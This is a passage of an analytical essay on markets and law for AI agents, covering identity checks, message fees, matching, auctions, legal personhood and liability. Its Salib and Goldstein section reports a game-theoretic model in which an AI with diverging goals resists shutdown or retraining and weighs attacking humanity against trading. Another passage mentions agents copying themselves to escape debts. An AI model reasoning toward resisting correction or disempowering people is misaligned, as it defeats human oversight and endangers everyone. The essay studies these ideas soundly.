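In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues, the economist David Rothschild expects neither kind of agent to last in its present form. Agents that click through pages meant for people are error-prone and put their makers in conflict with the sites, while a shop's own chatbot serves the shop. He thinks they will probably be replaced by an assistant that the consumer controls and that deals directly with businesses' agents. He adds that large platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate with theirs. This would lock in customers and let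 the platforms capture most of the gains. He also concedes that closed platforms are popular because they are safer for users. Amazon's conduct fits his worry better than his prediction, so an open market for agents may need platforms to agree to it or regulators to require it.

### Knowing who is behind an agent

A shop that admits outside agents still needs to know whom it is dealing with. The simplest check is a log-in, but Shahidi and colleagues note that someone can log in and then launch an agent that sends spam. If the shop bans that person, they can open another account.

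Proof of personhood is meant to stop this by establishing that each account belongs to a different human. The World project scans irises to do so. Tomašev and colleagues describe an alternative, BrightID, which checks a person's connections to others whom the system has already verified. Such systems can let people use agents while stopping one person from collecting a hundred shares of something meant for everyone. But they need very wide adoption to be useful, and a verified person can still commit fraud.

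Others need an agent's record to judge whether it is trustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed certificates that reveal tampering. A marketplace could issue one to a seller's agent after 400 completed sales, and the agent would show it to buyers' agents elsewhere. Those agents could check the signature without contacting the marketplace, but they would still have to trust the marketplace.

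Credentials need to be tied to a lasting identity. Tomašev and colleagues propose identifiers that an agent or its owner controls, so that a seller can take its record from one platform to another. An agent that exists for a single task could use a disposable identifier. But cheats could also discard an identifier to escape a bad record, so an agent with no history would probably have to offer some other assurance, such as a deposit. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that regulators could revoke credentials, and perhaps even ban transactions with unregistered agents.

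Full identification has drawbacks too. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, because sellers would have raised their prices if they had known the buyer. A market could let an agent prove that it can pay without revealing to the seller whom it represents, while the market keeps the name on file for disputes.

### Putting a price on messages

Suppose a homeowner asks for quotes to repair a roof, and the job would earn a roofer $300 in profit. If writing a quote takes $10 worth of time, quoting is worthwhile only for roofers with at least a one-in-30 chance of getting the job. If an agent can write one for a cent, a chance of one in 30,000 is enough. The homeowner then has hundreds of quotes to read, or has to pay for an agent to read them.

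Messages also become less informative when writing them takes no effort. Employers used to be able to take a tailored cover letter as a sign that the applicant cared enough to write it. Shahidi and colleagues describe how AI-written applications can flood employers and make good candidates harder to find. Funders face similar floods of grant applications.

A fee can restore some of the cost of sending a quote. If each quote costs the homeowner 50 cents to read, a 50-cent fee makes the sender bear that cost, and only roofers with a better than about one-in-600 chance of winning the job can expect to profit from sending one. Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms may charge for each post, and they expect online shops to add fees or limits to deter fake listings.

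Unlike a flat fee, a refundable deposit can cost unsuitable senders more than suitable ones. Suppose each roofer deposits $2 per quote and gets it back if the homeowner finds the quote relevant. A suitable roofer who gets it back nine times out of ten loses 20 cents per quote on average, while an unsuitable one who gets it back one time in ten loses $1.80. The homeowner shouldn't keep the forfeited deposits, because that would give them a reason to call every quote irrelevant.

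Websites face a similar problem with visitors that read pages but never look at adverts. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a "pay-per-crawl" feature that lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. Shahidi and colleagues expect sites to build separate entrances for agents, with traffic limits and prices that software can read. They see payment as central to disputes over access. A platform that earns nothing from agents may invest less in its data, while one with too much control can shut out competitors. A charge that covers only the traffic would probably not satisfy Amazon, which also stands to lose advertising and influence over what people buy.

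Charges can also prevent the trades that agents are best at. Rothschild expects much of the value of agent markets to come from purchases too small for a human to bother arranging, such as a piece of content for less than a cent. A 50-cent fee would eliminate these purchases, so message charges make more sense where somebody has to spend time or money on the reply.

Haggling can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents don't get tired or impatient, so they can hold many negotiations at once and start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme version high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with automated share trading, and warn that it could favour people with the most computing power. A fee per offer would reduce the number of offers but hurt poorer users most. A cap on offers per person would treat users more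 equally, if the market can tell people apart.

### Rankings too long for people to write

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for matching two groups, such as workers and employers, in 1962. It is called deferred acceptance, because employers don't commit to anyone until the end. Everyone first ranks the options on the other side. For example, three workers and three employers with one job each might submit these lists:

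| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bakery | Library | Garage |
| Ben | Bakery | Garage | Library |
| Chloe | Library | Bakery | Garage |
| Bakery | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| Garage | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| Library | Ana | Chloe | Ben |

The matching then goes as follows:

1. Ana and Ben apply to the bakery, and Chloe applies to the library. The bakery provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana. The library provisionally keeps Chloe.
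2. Ana applies to the library, which prefers her to Chloe and so rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe applies to the bakery, which prefers her to Ben and so rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to the garage, which has no other applicant. Everyone now has a place, and the provisional matches become final.

Ana goes to the library, Ben to the garage and Chloe to the bakery. The result is stable, which means that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. If employers had to accept their best applicant immediately, Ben would get the bakery job and Chloe the library job in the first round, leaving Ana with the garage. Ana and the library would then both want to break their agreements and work together.

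When workers apply to employers under deferred acceptance, a worker also cannot get a better job by submitting a false preference list, though an employer can sometimes get a better worker that way.

Matching workers to jobs from ranked lists is difficult because the lists take so long to make. Ranking 1,000 jobs takes at least 8,500 comparisons between pairs, or almost 24 hours at ten seconds each, and employers have to rank the workers too. Shahidi and colleagues say this is why platforms such as Upwork and Tinder use simple recommendations instead, which tend to show everyone the same popular options and leave many people unmatched. An AI agent could read a paragraph about someone's tastes and rank thousands of options. It could also notice preferences the person hasn't mentioned, such as a house buyer's tendency to choose places with large windows near parks.

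The match is guaranteed to be stable only under the lists that the agents submit. Suppose Ana's agent mistakenly ranks the garage above the library. After the bakery rejects her, she applies to the garage and gets the job, while Ben keeps the bakery and Chloe keeps the library. Ana ends up with her last choice, and the library and bakery each get their second choice instead of their first. The match still counts as stable because the submitted lists include the mistake. Errors like this could be common, given how often the agents in Anthropic's book-trading experiment misjudged people's tastes.

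Rothschild argues that researchers often compare agents with an all-knowing ideal when they should compare them with people. He adds that an agent may guess a user's preferences wrongly because the user hasn't decided what they want. Few people would rank 1,000 jobs at all, so an agent's flawed ranking should be compared with a platform's list of recommendations. Shahidi and colleagues make a plausible case that the agent's ranking would be better, but they offer no trial evidence.

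They also propose a way for agents to ask awkward questions. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry that asking will put the employer off. If every applicant's agent asks every question the law permits and passes on only the answers its user needs, the employer can't tell from the questions who wanted to know. This works only if applicants can't opt out, because otherwise using an agent that asks everything would itself signal that the applicant had an awkward question.

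### Equal budgets and the envy test

A university might have a fixed amount of computing time to share among its researchers, some of whom have much better agents than others. For cases like this, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions based on an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. Prices would rise for the resources that many users wanted most.

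Dworkin judged such an auction by the envy test. A division passes if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle and unspent money than their own.

Suppose users A and B have 100 credits each. There are 10 compute slots and 10 data hours, and the market splits each resource in proportion to the credits bid on it. A values a compute slot at 3 and a data hour at 1, and B values them the other way round. If each agent bids everything on the resource its user prefers, A gets all the compute and B gets all the data, and each bundle is worth 30 to its owner. An equal split would give each user a bundle worth 20.

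Now suppose B's agent misunderstands its user and bids everything on compute. Each user gets 5 compute slots, worth 15 to A and 5 to B, and nobody gets the data. The bundles are identical, so neither user envies the other and the auction passes the test, even though B has a sixth of the value a competent agent would have obtained. The envy test compares users with one another, so it doesn't detect poor representation.

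A check for envy can detect some kinds of strategic bidding. If A's agent expects B's to bid only on data, it can bid 1 credit on compute and 99 on data. It wins all 10 compute slots because nobody else bids on them. A's bundle is then worth about 35 to A, and B's is worth about 15 to B. B would value A's bundle at about 25, so B envies A. If both agents bid strategically, they settle at 75 credits on their user's preferred resource and 25 on the other, where neither can gain by changing its bid. Both users then get less value than if both agents had bid straightforwardly.

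| Bids | Worth to A | Worth to B | Envy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent bids 100 on its user's preferred resource | 30 | 30 | No |
| B's agent mistakenly bids 100 on compute | 15 | 5 | No |
| A's agent bids 1 on compute and 99 on data, B's bids 100 on data | 35 | 15 | B envies A |
| Both agents bid 75 on the preferred resource and 25 on the other | 25 | 25 | No |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively or make better use of what they win, so equal budgets don't guarantee a fair contest. A market could also check whether each user could have bought something better at the final prices. Given an accurate account of what B wants, that check would have caught the mistake by B's agent, because one credit would have bought all ten data hours. But the mistake came from the agent's account of what B wants.

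The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. In addition, a fair division may not produce the greatest total benefit. If A valued everything ten times as much as B did, total benefit would be greatest if A got everything. Economists call the benefit lost through fair division the "price of fairness".

### Separate currencies and missions

Equal budgets have little effect if users can top them up with their own money. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a special currency as a partial barrier around the agent market. It could also prevent top-ups if there were controls, and perhaps human oversight, where people exchange it for ordinary money. Making the currency easier to exchange would make it more useful for paying ordinary businesses but weaken its protection.

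The issuer could hand out new credits regularly, so that users can respond when their priorities change. It would also need proof of personhood or something similar to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person collects credits through many accounts.

An issuer can also decide what earns credits. Tomašev and colleagues describe "mission economies" in which agents earn currency for work on problems such as climate change or pandemics, building on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of organising markets around large public goals. They suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people because agents have simpler motives and software can check results and release payment automatically. There is little evidence for this conjecture, and they note that mission-oriented policies have yet to succeed in many areas.

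The paper also reports five criticisms of such policies: planners tend to oversimplify complicated problems, trust too much in direction from the top, involve too narrow a range of people, favour particular industries or solutions, and overlook harm to other goals. Agents could make the first problem worse by pursuing a measure literally. If a city paid agents to cut the electricity that homes draw from the grid at peak hours, an agent could be paid for switching a house to a diesel generator. The paper recommends paying for outcomes and not choosing the winning technology in advance, but outcomes such as clean air are often the hardest to measure.

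### Bidding for the right to act

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have tested a small market that uses virtual money to coordinate agents. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes their system, Economy of Minds, in which 10 to 17 agents work on a shared task. At each step, the agents estimate whether they can help and bid for the right to act. Agents whose actions help complete the task earn money and get more chances to act. Agents that repeatedly take useless actions lose money, and the system may eventually remove them. No human or central program assigns the roles.

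On a set of maths problems, a group of agents running on the language model Llama 3.1 got 15.9% right at first and 57% after practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent on the same model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market such as the auction, so the improvement didn't come simply from having more agents. The team also reports good results in finance, scientific research, chip design and the coordination of computing systems.

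The gain over a single agent in maths was about five percentage points, on a model that is now old. A group may also use more computing power than one agent. The researchers still plan to compare groups with stronger or longer-running single models on equal computing budgets. Their agents all work towards the same result, whereas agents in most markets represent people who want different things. Removing an agent that runs out of money is sensible in a software team, but in a Dworkin auction it would leave a user with no representative.

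Sharing rewards is also harder when agents hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues imagine an agent that answers a user with help from a second agent, which relies on a third. They want credit to pass back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was, so that agents have a reason to specialise.

### What copying changes

A plumber who trains an apprentice spends years creating a competitor, whereas an agent's skill can be copied in moments. Gurney (2026) argues in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that this difference changes which institutions are possible. Human contracts assume that a single person who persists over time has the skill, does the work, bears the responsibility and receives the payment. With agents, a designer can assign each of these to a different party.

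To show this, Gurney simulated a market with 16 providers of route planning, an exact copy of each provider's planning skill, and eight customers. The customers posted 64 tasks, which competed for four computing slots. The same copies did the same work under three sets of rules:

- In the first, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and earned its own money.
- In the second, copying created no new participant. The original owner licensed the skill and collected the payment, while a temporary program with no account did each task and then disappeared.
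- In the third, each copy was a successor that took on the original's commitments but not its money. All the relatives shared the duty to do a task, and the one that did it earned the payment.

Every task succeeded, and the technical record was identical in all three runs. The market ended with 40 participants under the first and third rules, and with 24 participants plus 64 temporary programs under the second. The rules differed on who existed, who owned the skill and who had to perform, but an observer could not have seen this from the work alone.

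The simulation shows that the rules can run as software, and that a designer has to choose between them. If Gurney's first rule applied in an auction that gave each supplier 100 credits, an owner could double its budget by copying its agent. Under the second rule, copying would bring no extra credits, because the copy would have no account. The simulation doesn't show which rules are more efficient, as Gurney acknowledges. Because nothing failed during the run, it also couldn't test what happens when a copy breaks a promise that its relatives share.

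## Can an agent own property, or does everything it holds belong to someone else?

A designer can let agents own things inside a simulated market, as Gurney did, but a court today would not treat them as owners. An AI agent lacks legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property or being sued. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a US law review article, that AI systems currently have no rights or duties, however capable they are, and are themselves someone's property.

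Whatever an agent holds therefore belongs to a person or a company, usually its principal. If a user gives an agent $500 and it buys a lamp for $200, the user owns the lamp and the remaining $300. If a scammer then tricks the agent into sending away the $300, the user loses it. Tomašev and colleagues imagine research agents paying one another for data. In law, that money would pass between the organisations behind the agents.

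### Holding the keys

Ownership is a right that courts enforce, while control is the ability to move the money. Whoever has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a secret number, controls the money in it. A thief who copies the key can move the money without owning it, and an owner who loses the only copy can no longer move it. Software can hold a key too. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that Bitcoin lets a program do business on its own account, with no bank and no financial link to an existing person or company.

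The question of who owns an agent's property matters most when nobody can find the owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. A dead person's property normally passes to heirs, or to the state if there are none, so the agent's money would still belong to someone. But the heirs may not know the agent exists, and nobody alive may have the key. Other owners hide behind anonymous shell companies. Someone harmed by the agent may then have nobody to sue, even though the agent has money.

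### The argument for giving AIs property

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose letting highly capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as companies can. They think this would make people safer.

Their argument starts with an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner has a reason to switch it off or retrain it, because an AI that spends computing power on its own aims is worth less than one that doesn't. The AI can't achieve its aims if that happens, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI as two players, who can either leave each other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently. They assign these payoffs:

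| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The AI gets more by attacking whether humans attack (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be switched off.

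Salib and Goldstein also consider a law against deleting AIs. If it raised the AI's payoff for obeying to 1,500 and left humans with 3,500 from the AI's work, the AI would prefer obeying to fighting and humans would prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, so the arrangement would be stable. But that stability depends on the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting, which would leave them with less than 3,000. They would then do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI would attack. Humans also give something up under such a law, so an AI might doubt that they would keep it.

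Trade is different because both sides gain. In the model, each side gets 1 if there is no deal and 3 if a deal goes through. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, so neither side risks a deal. If a court can make a cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

Courts couldn't enforce a contract in which humans and an AI agreed not to attack each other, since a successful attacker would leave no court standing. They can enforce small deals, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another deal the following week. If each deal earns both sides 3 points, each side has 5,001 points after 1,667 deals, more than either could get by attacking. The AI needs property rights so that its owner can't confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue for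 harm so that people can't threaten it into accepting bad terms.

### How well the argument holds up

The figure of 1,667 treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But sometimes no number of deals would be enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth:

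total = 3 ÷ *d*

Trading for ever is worth more than the 5,000 from attacking only if *d*, the discount per deal, is below 0.06%. That limit allows for a discount of about 20% a year with one deal a day, but only about 3% with one deal a week. At 0.1% per deal, trading for ever is worth 3,000, so attacking is worth more. The same formula applies if *d* is the chance after each deal that trade ends for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein say that their numbers are only illustrative, and bigger gains would raise the limit. At 30 points per deal, it would be 0.6%.

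A more serious problem is that the payoff for attacking stays at 5,000 while the traders keep getting richer. An AI that won could presumably keep producing things with whatever it had seized, so trade would be worth more than attacking only if people could still do something useful for the AI.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs might still pay people for work, even if AIs become better at everything. They compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument would fail if the AI were short of that, because it would do better to take the energy people use.

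Even if trade pays best, an AI that expects an attack should still attack first, because it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Suppose that lasting trade is worth *V* to the AI, and *p* is the probability that humans will trade and not attack immediately. Trading is the better bet only if:

*p* > 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000)

If *V* is 5,001, the AI needs to be 99.9% sure that humans will be peaceful. It needs to be 50% sure if *V* is 6,000, and only 10% sure if *V* is 14,000. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans would be giving up something valuable when they didn't have to, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

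They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These studies are only weak evidence about AI because they are about people, who can't copy themselves or be retrained by their opponents.

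Property could also make a dangerous AI more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They also oppose giving AIs the right to reproduce or broad privacy rights. In their view, an AI with property is easier to regulate, because a court can fine it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have an inalienable right to own its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the computing resources it needs to exist. Creditors presumably could not seize these assets, even if they were the most valuable things the AI had. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that there is less conflict between rights and safety, because people can take an AI offline temporarily without harming it permanently.

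None of this gives much reason to let a shopping agent own its wallet. Salib and Goldstein consider current systems too weak to threaten humanity, and say that giving such systems rights would make little difference to the danger they pose. They also note that today's AIs sometimes make foolish bargains, as children do, and that most US states let children cancel their contracts.

### Personhood in parts

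Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as needed, and they avoid the question of what an AI really is. A person may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Similarly, a court could hold an agent responsible for damage without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

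Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software. Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claims against the ship itself. Officials can arrest the ship, and a court can order its sale if the owner doesn't pay.

Software is harder for a court to seize than a ship. A court can order a bank to freeze an agent's account, but it may be unable to take cryptocurrency if only the agent has the key. The agent might also copy itself and start again under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a phoenix company, which dishonest directors set up to escape an old company's debts. Like Tomašev and colleagues, they suggest giving agents lasting identities, which they would back with substantial money. Alternatively, agents could be allowed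 to trade only as members of supervised networks.

Requiring a responsible owner for every agent would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because owners die or hide, and those who can be found may argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that companies have to register before they can sue or be sued, and that no comparable system exists for agents. One option is to register each agent to an identified person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But few areas of law hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor control, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" won't foresee a lot of what it does. Lawmakers would probably have to write new liability rules.

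Hadfield and Koh's other option is to make the agent a legal person, with assets in its own name that a court could seize. Leibo and colleagues cite them as suggesting that certain AIs should register as legal persons, but Hadfield and Koh don't choose between the two options. Registering agents to humans seems the better starting point for ordinary commerce, because banks and marketplaces can refuse unregistered agents. This would still miss agents that trade elsewhere.

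Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, oppose legal personhood for AI. They were responding to a European proposal to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. They argue that such a person would be hard to hold to account when it violated other people's rights, and that this outweighs any moral interest personhood might protect. For example, a haulage firm could make each of its delivery robots a legal person with $1,000 in the bank. The firm would keep the profits, and anyone injured by a robot could recover no more than its $1,000.

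This objection is strongest when the agent has an owner to shield. It is weaker against the proposal by Leibo and colleagues for agents whose owners can't be found, because the injured person would otherwise get nothing. But if the law treated ownerless agents as persons, owners would have a reason to disappear.

### Companies run by software

An agent may be able to get most of the benefits of personhood without any new law. Bayern's proposal uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of US company whose owners are called members. The founder writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to carry out the software's decisions. The founder then leaves, and the company continues without any members. The company can own the wallet, sign contracts, sue and be sued, although the software itself has no rights. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities*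 credits Bayern with showing that anyone could give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of an LLC.

Critics have objected that courts would find some way to stop this, perhaps out of fear of robots or because law exists for humans. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects these objections. Bayern also argues, on an Oxford law blog, that requiring human members would achieve little, because an LLC could have thousands of members who can act only if they all agree, leaving nobody really in charge.

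Bayern adds that one permissive jurisdiction may be enough. Courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a company run by software could be set up in that jurisdiction and do business elsewhere. This makes such companies hard to prevent, though a marketplace or bank could still refuse to deal with one that has no humans behind it.

The structure also allows for accountability if the company has enough money, because a court can give judgment against it as it would against any other LLC. However, creditors can normally collect only from the company's own assets, so the company can shield people from liability in the same way as an electronic person.

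### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states have moved to rule out personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (29 June 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri when the article was published. The article criticises these measures as premature and too categorical, because they close the question permanently while research on AI continues.

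The Idaho and Utah laws deny personhood to the AI itself, so they may not affect Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is broader. As introduced, it would bar an AI from owning or controlling any form of property and from serving as a company's director or manager, according to an Ohio Legislature analysis. The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to hold the human responsible, not the machine that person hid behind, News From The States reports. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would also declare all AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood.

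Under the Ohio bill, an AI's assets would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". If a software company builds an agent, a shop offers it to customers and a customer tells it what to buy, the phrase doesn't settle which of them would own the money in the agent's wallet. The bill might also have little effect on a company formed in a state that lets software manage companies, if Ohio's courts applied that state's law to the company's management.

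Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The rule doesn't address whether an AI can be a legal person, and the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Who pays for $50,000 of harm?

Suppose an agent that trades spare parts for its owner holds $10,000 in a wallet. It wrongly cancels a factory's orders, which costs the factory $50,000. The owner has plenty of money, nobody has insurance, and no one else is at fault. The table shows who would bear the loss under each rule if courts could take money from the wallet.

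| Rule | Paid from the agent's $10,000 | Paid by the owner from other money | Left with the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law, owner liable | $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Present law, owner not liable | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Present law, owner can't be found | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Ownerless agent treated like a ship | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Agent registered to a person who answers for everything it does | $10,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
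| Agent is a legal person | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Company run by software | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

A ban on AI personhood wouldn't change the first two rows. The $10,000 would belong to the owner, who would pay if liable. If the owner isn't liable, the factory can't claim even the $10,000, because the agent has no property of its own. The factory would then be better off if the agent were a legal person. If the owner is liable, personhood would leave the factory $40,000 worse off.

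An agent with personhood could also owe the remaining $40,000 and pay it from later earnings. At $5,000 a year, that would take eight years, if the agent kept working and didn't transfer its business to a copy.

Limiting the owner's loss can also encourage harmful risks. Suppose the agent considers a deal that has a 90% chance of earning its owner $4,000 and a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. The average gain is $3,600 and the average harm is $5,000, so an owner who had to pay for all the harm would turn it down. If the owner can lose only the $10,000 in the wallet, the owner's average loss falls to $1,000, and the deal earns the owner an average profit of $2,600.

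Leibo and colleagues propose a remedy based on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. A fund of only $10,000 would leave the factory $40,000 short, the same shortfall as under personhood. If the law required $50,000 of insurance, the factory would get all its money back. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $5,000 to cover the deal, so the owner would again have a reason to turn the deal down.

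## When does an agent's contract or payment bind its user?

A court can make someone pay for what an agent did only if the law treats the agent's act as that person's own. Lawyers call this attribution. An agent can't itself be a party to a contract, so a purchase it makes either counts as its user's purchase or has no buyer.

Whether a contract binds the user depends largely on what the seller could reasonably believe, while a bank's right to take the money from the user's account depends on what the user authorised. A user may therefore owe a seller for a purchase that the bank should not have paid for.

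### Contracts that nobody read

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, issued the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has since adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the shop's software will then complete the sale.

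A contract normally requires intention, which is a problem if only software took part. The drafters reasoned that the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine, because the machine is their tool. If a carmaker sets its computer to order parts when stock runs low, and the supplier's computer accepts the order, the carmaker has bought the parts.

Under Section 9, an electronic message or signature counts as a person's if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of their software. The other side can prove this in any way, for example by showing that a password check or signing key worked. Without such evidence, a seller may be unable to show that an order came from Ana's agent rather than a thief with her login.

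The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. Its definition of an electronic agent (reproduced on OpenJurist) covers programs that act without a person's review at the time. A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because such a program helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (text on Justia). Other law determines when an action is attributable in this way.

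### A protection that delegating removes

Section 10 of UETA protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. Suppose Ben wants one lamp but types 11 into a shop's ordering system. If the system gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, he can cancel, provided he tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and hasn't used them. A shop can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, but it can't remove the protection through its terms and conditions.

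If Ben's own agent orders the 11 lamps, the protection doesn't apply, because it covers only errors that an individual makes. Ben has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less generous. In the US, when only one side was mistaken about a basic fact, that side can usually cancel only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. Even then, the mistaken side can't cancel if the court decides it had accepted the risk of being wrong.

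Section 10 also lets one side cancel a mistaken order if both sides had agreed to use a procedure for catching errors, only that side followed it, and the procedure would have caught the mistake. This applies to machine errors as well as human ones. For example, a marketplace could require both agents to confirm any order for more than five items. If only the shop's agent skipped the check, Ben could cancel.

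The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming. They foresaw that software might learn from experience, but left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

### Looking into the programmer's mind

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how a court can deal with a mistake when only programs were trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could find someone to trade with. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange soon had few normal orders left.

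B2C2, another market-maker, used software written mostly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. To keep the software running when there were too few orders to work from, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Two of Quoine's customers had borrowed ether. When the exchange's system calculated that they might not be able to repay, it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was now about 10 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

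Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 couldn't fairly exploit. Neither side's staff had seen the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a contract could fail if two conditions held:

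- The programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer.
- The programmer acted to take advantage of that mistake.

The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered the time from then until the contract was made, so a programmer who discovers a problem later and leaves the program running could also lose the deal.

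The majority found no mistake that justified undoing the trades, and nothing in Quoine's terms that let it cancel them on its own. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have undone the trades because any reasonable trader would have recognised at once that a serious error had caused them.

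The majority considered it important that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. A Singapore law article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, points out that every step of a deterministic program goes back to a decision by its programmer. Non-deterministic systems, such as those built with machine learning, can give different outputs for the same input.

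That isn't true of a shopping agent built on a language model. The engineers who trained the model probably never thought about second-hand bicycles, and the user who typed one line of instructions doesn't know what the agent will agree to. Even if the agent's log shows that it noticed the other side's error, a court would have to decide whether to treat the user as having noticed it too. Mance's approach seems easier to apply to such agents, because a judge can decide what a reasonable trader would have noticed without finding a programmer who had thought about it. But it would give traders less certainty, since more deals would be open to challenge.

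### A company and its chatbot

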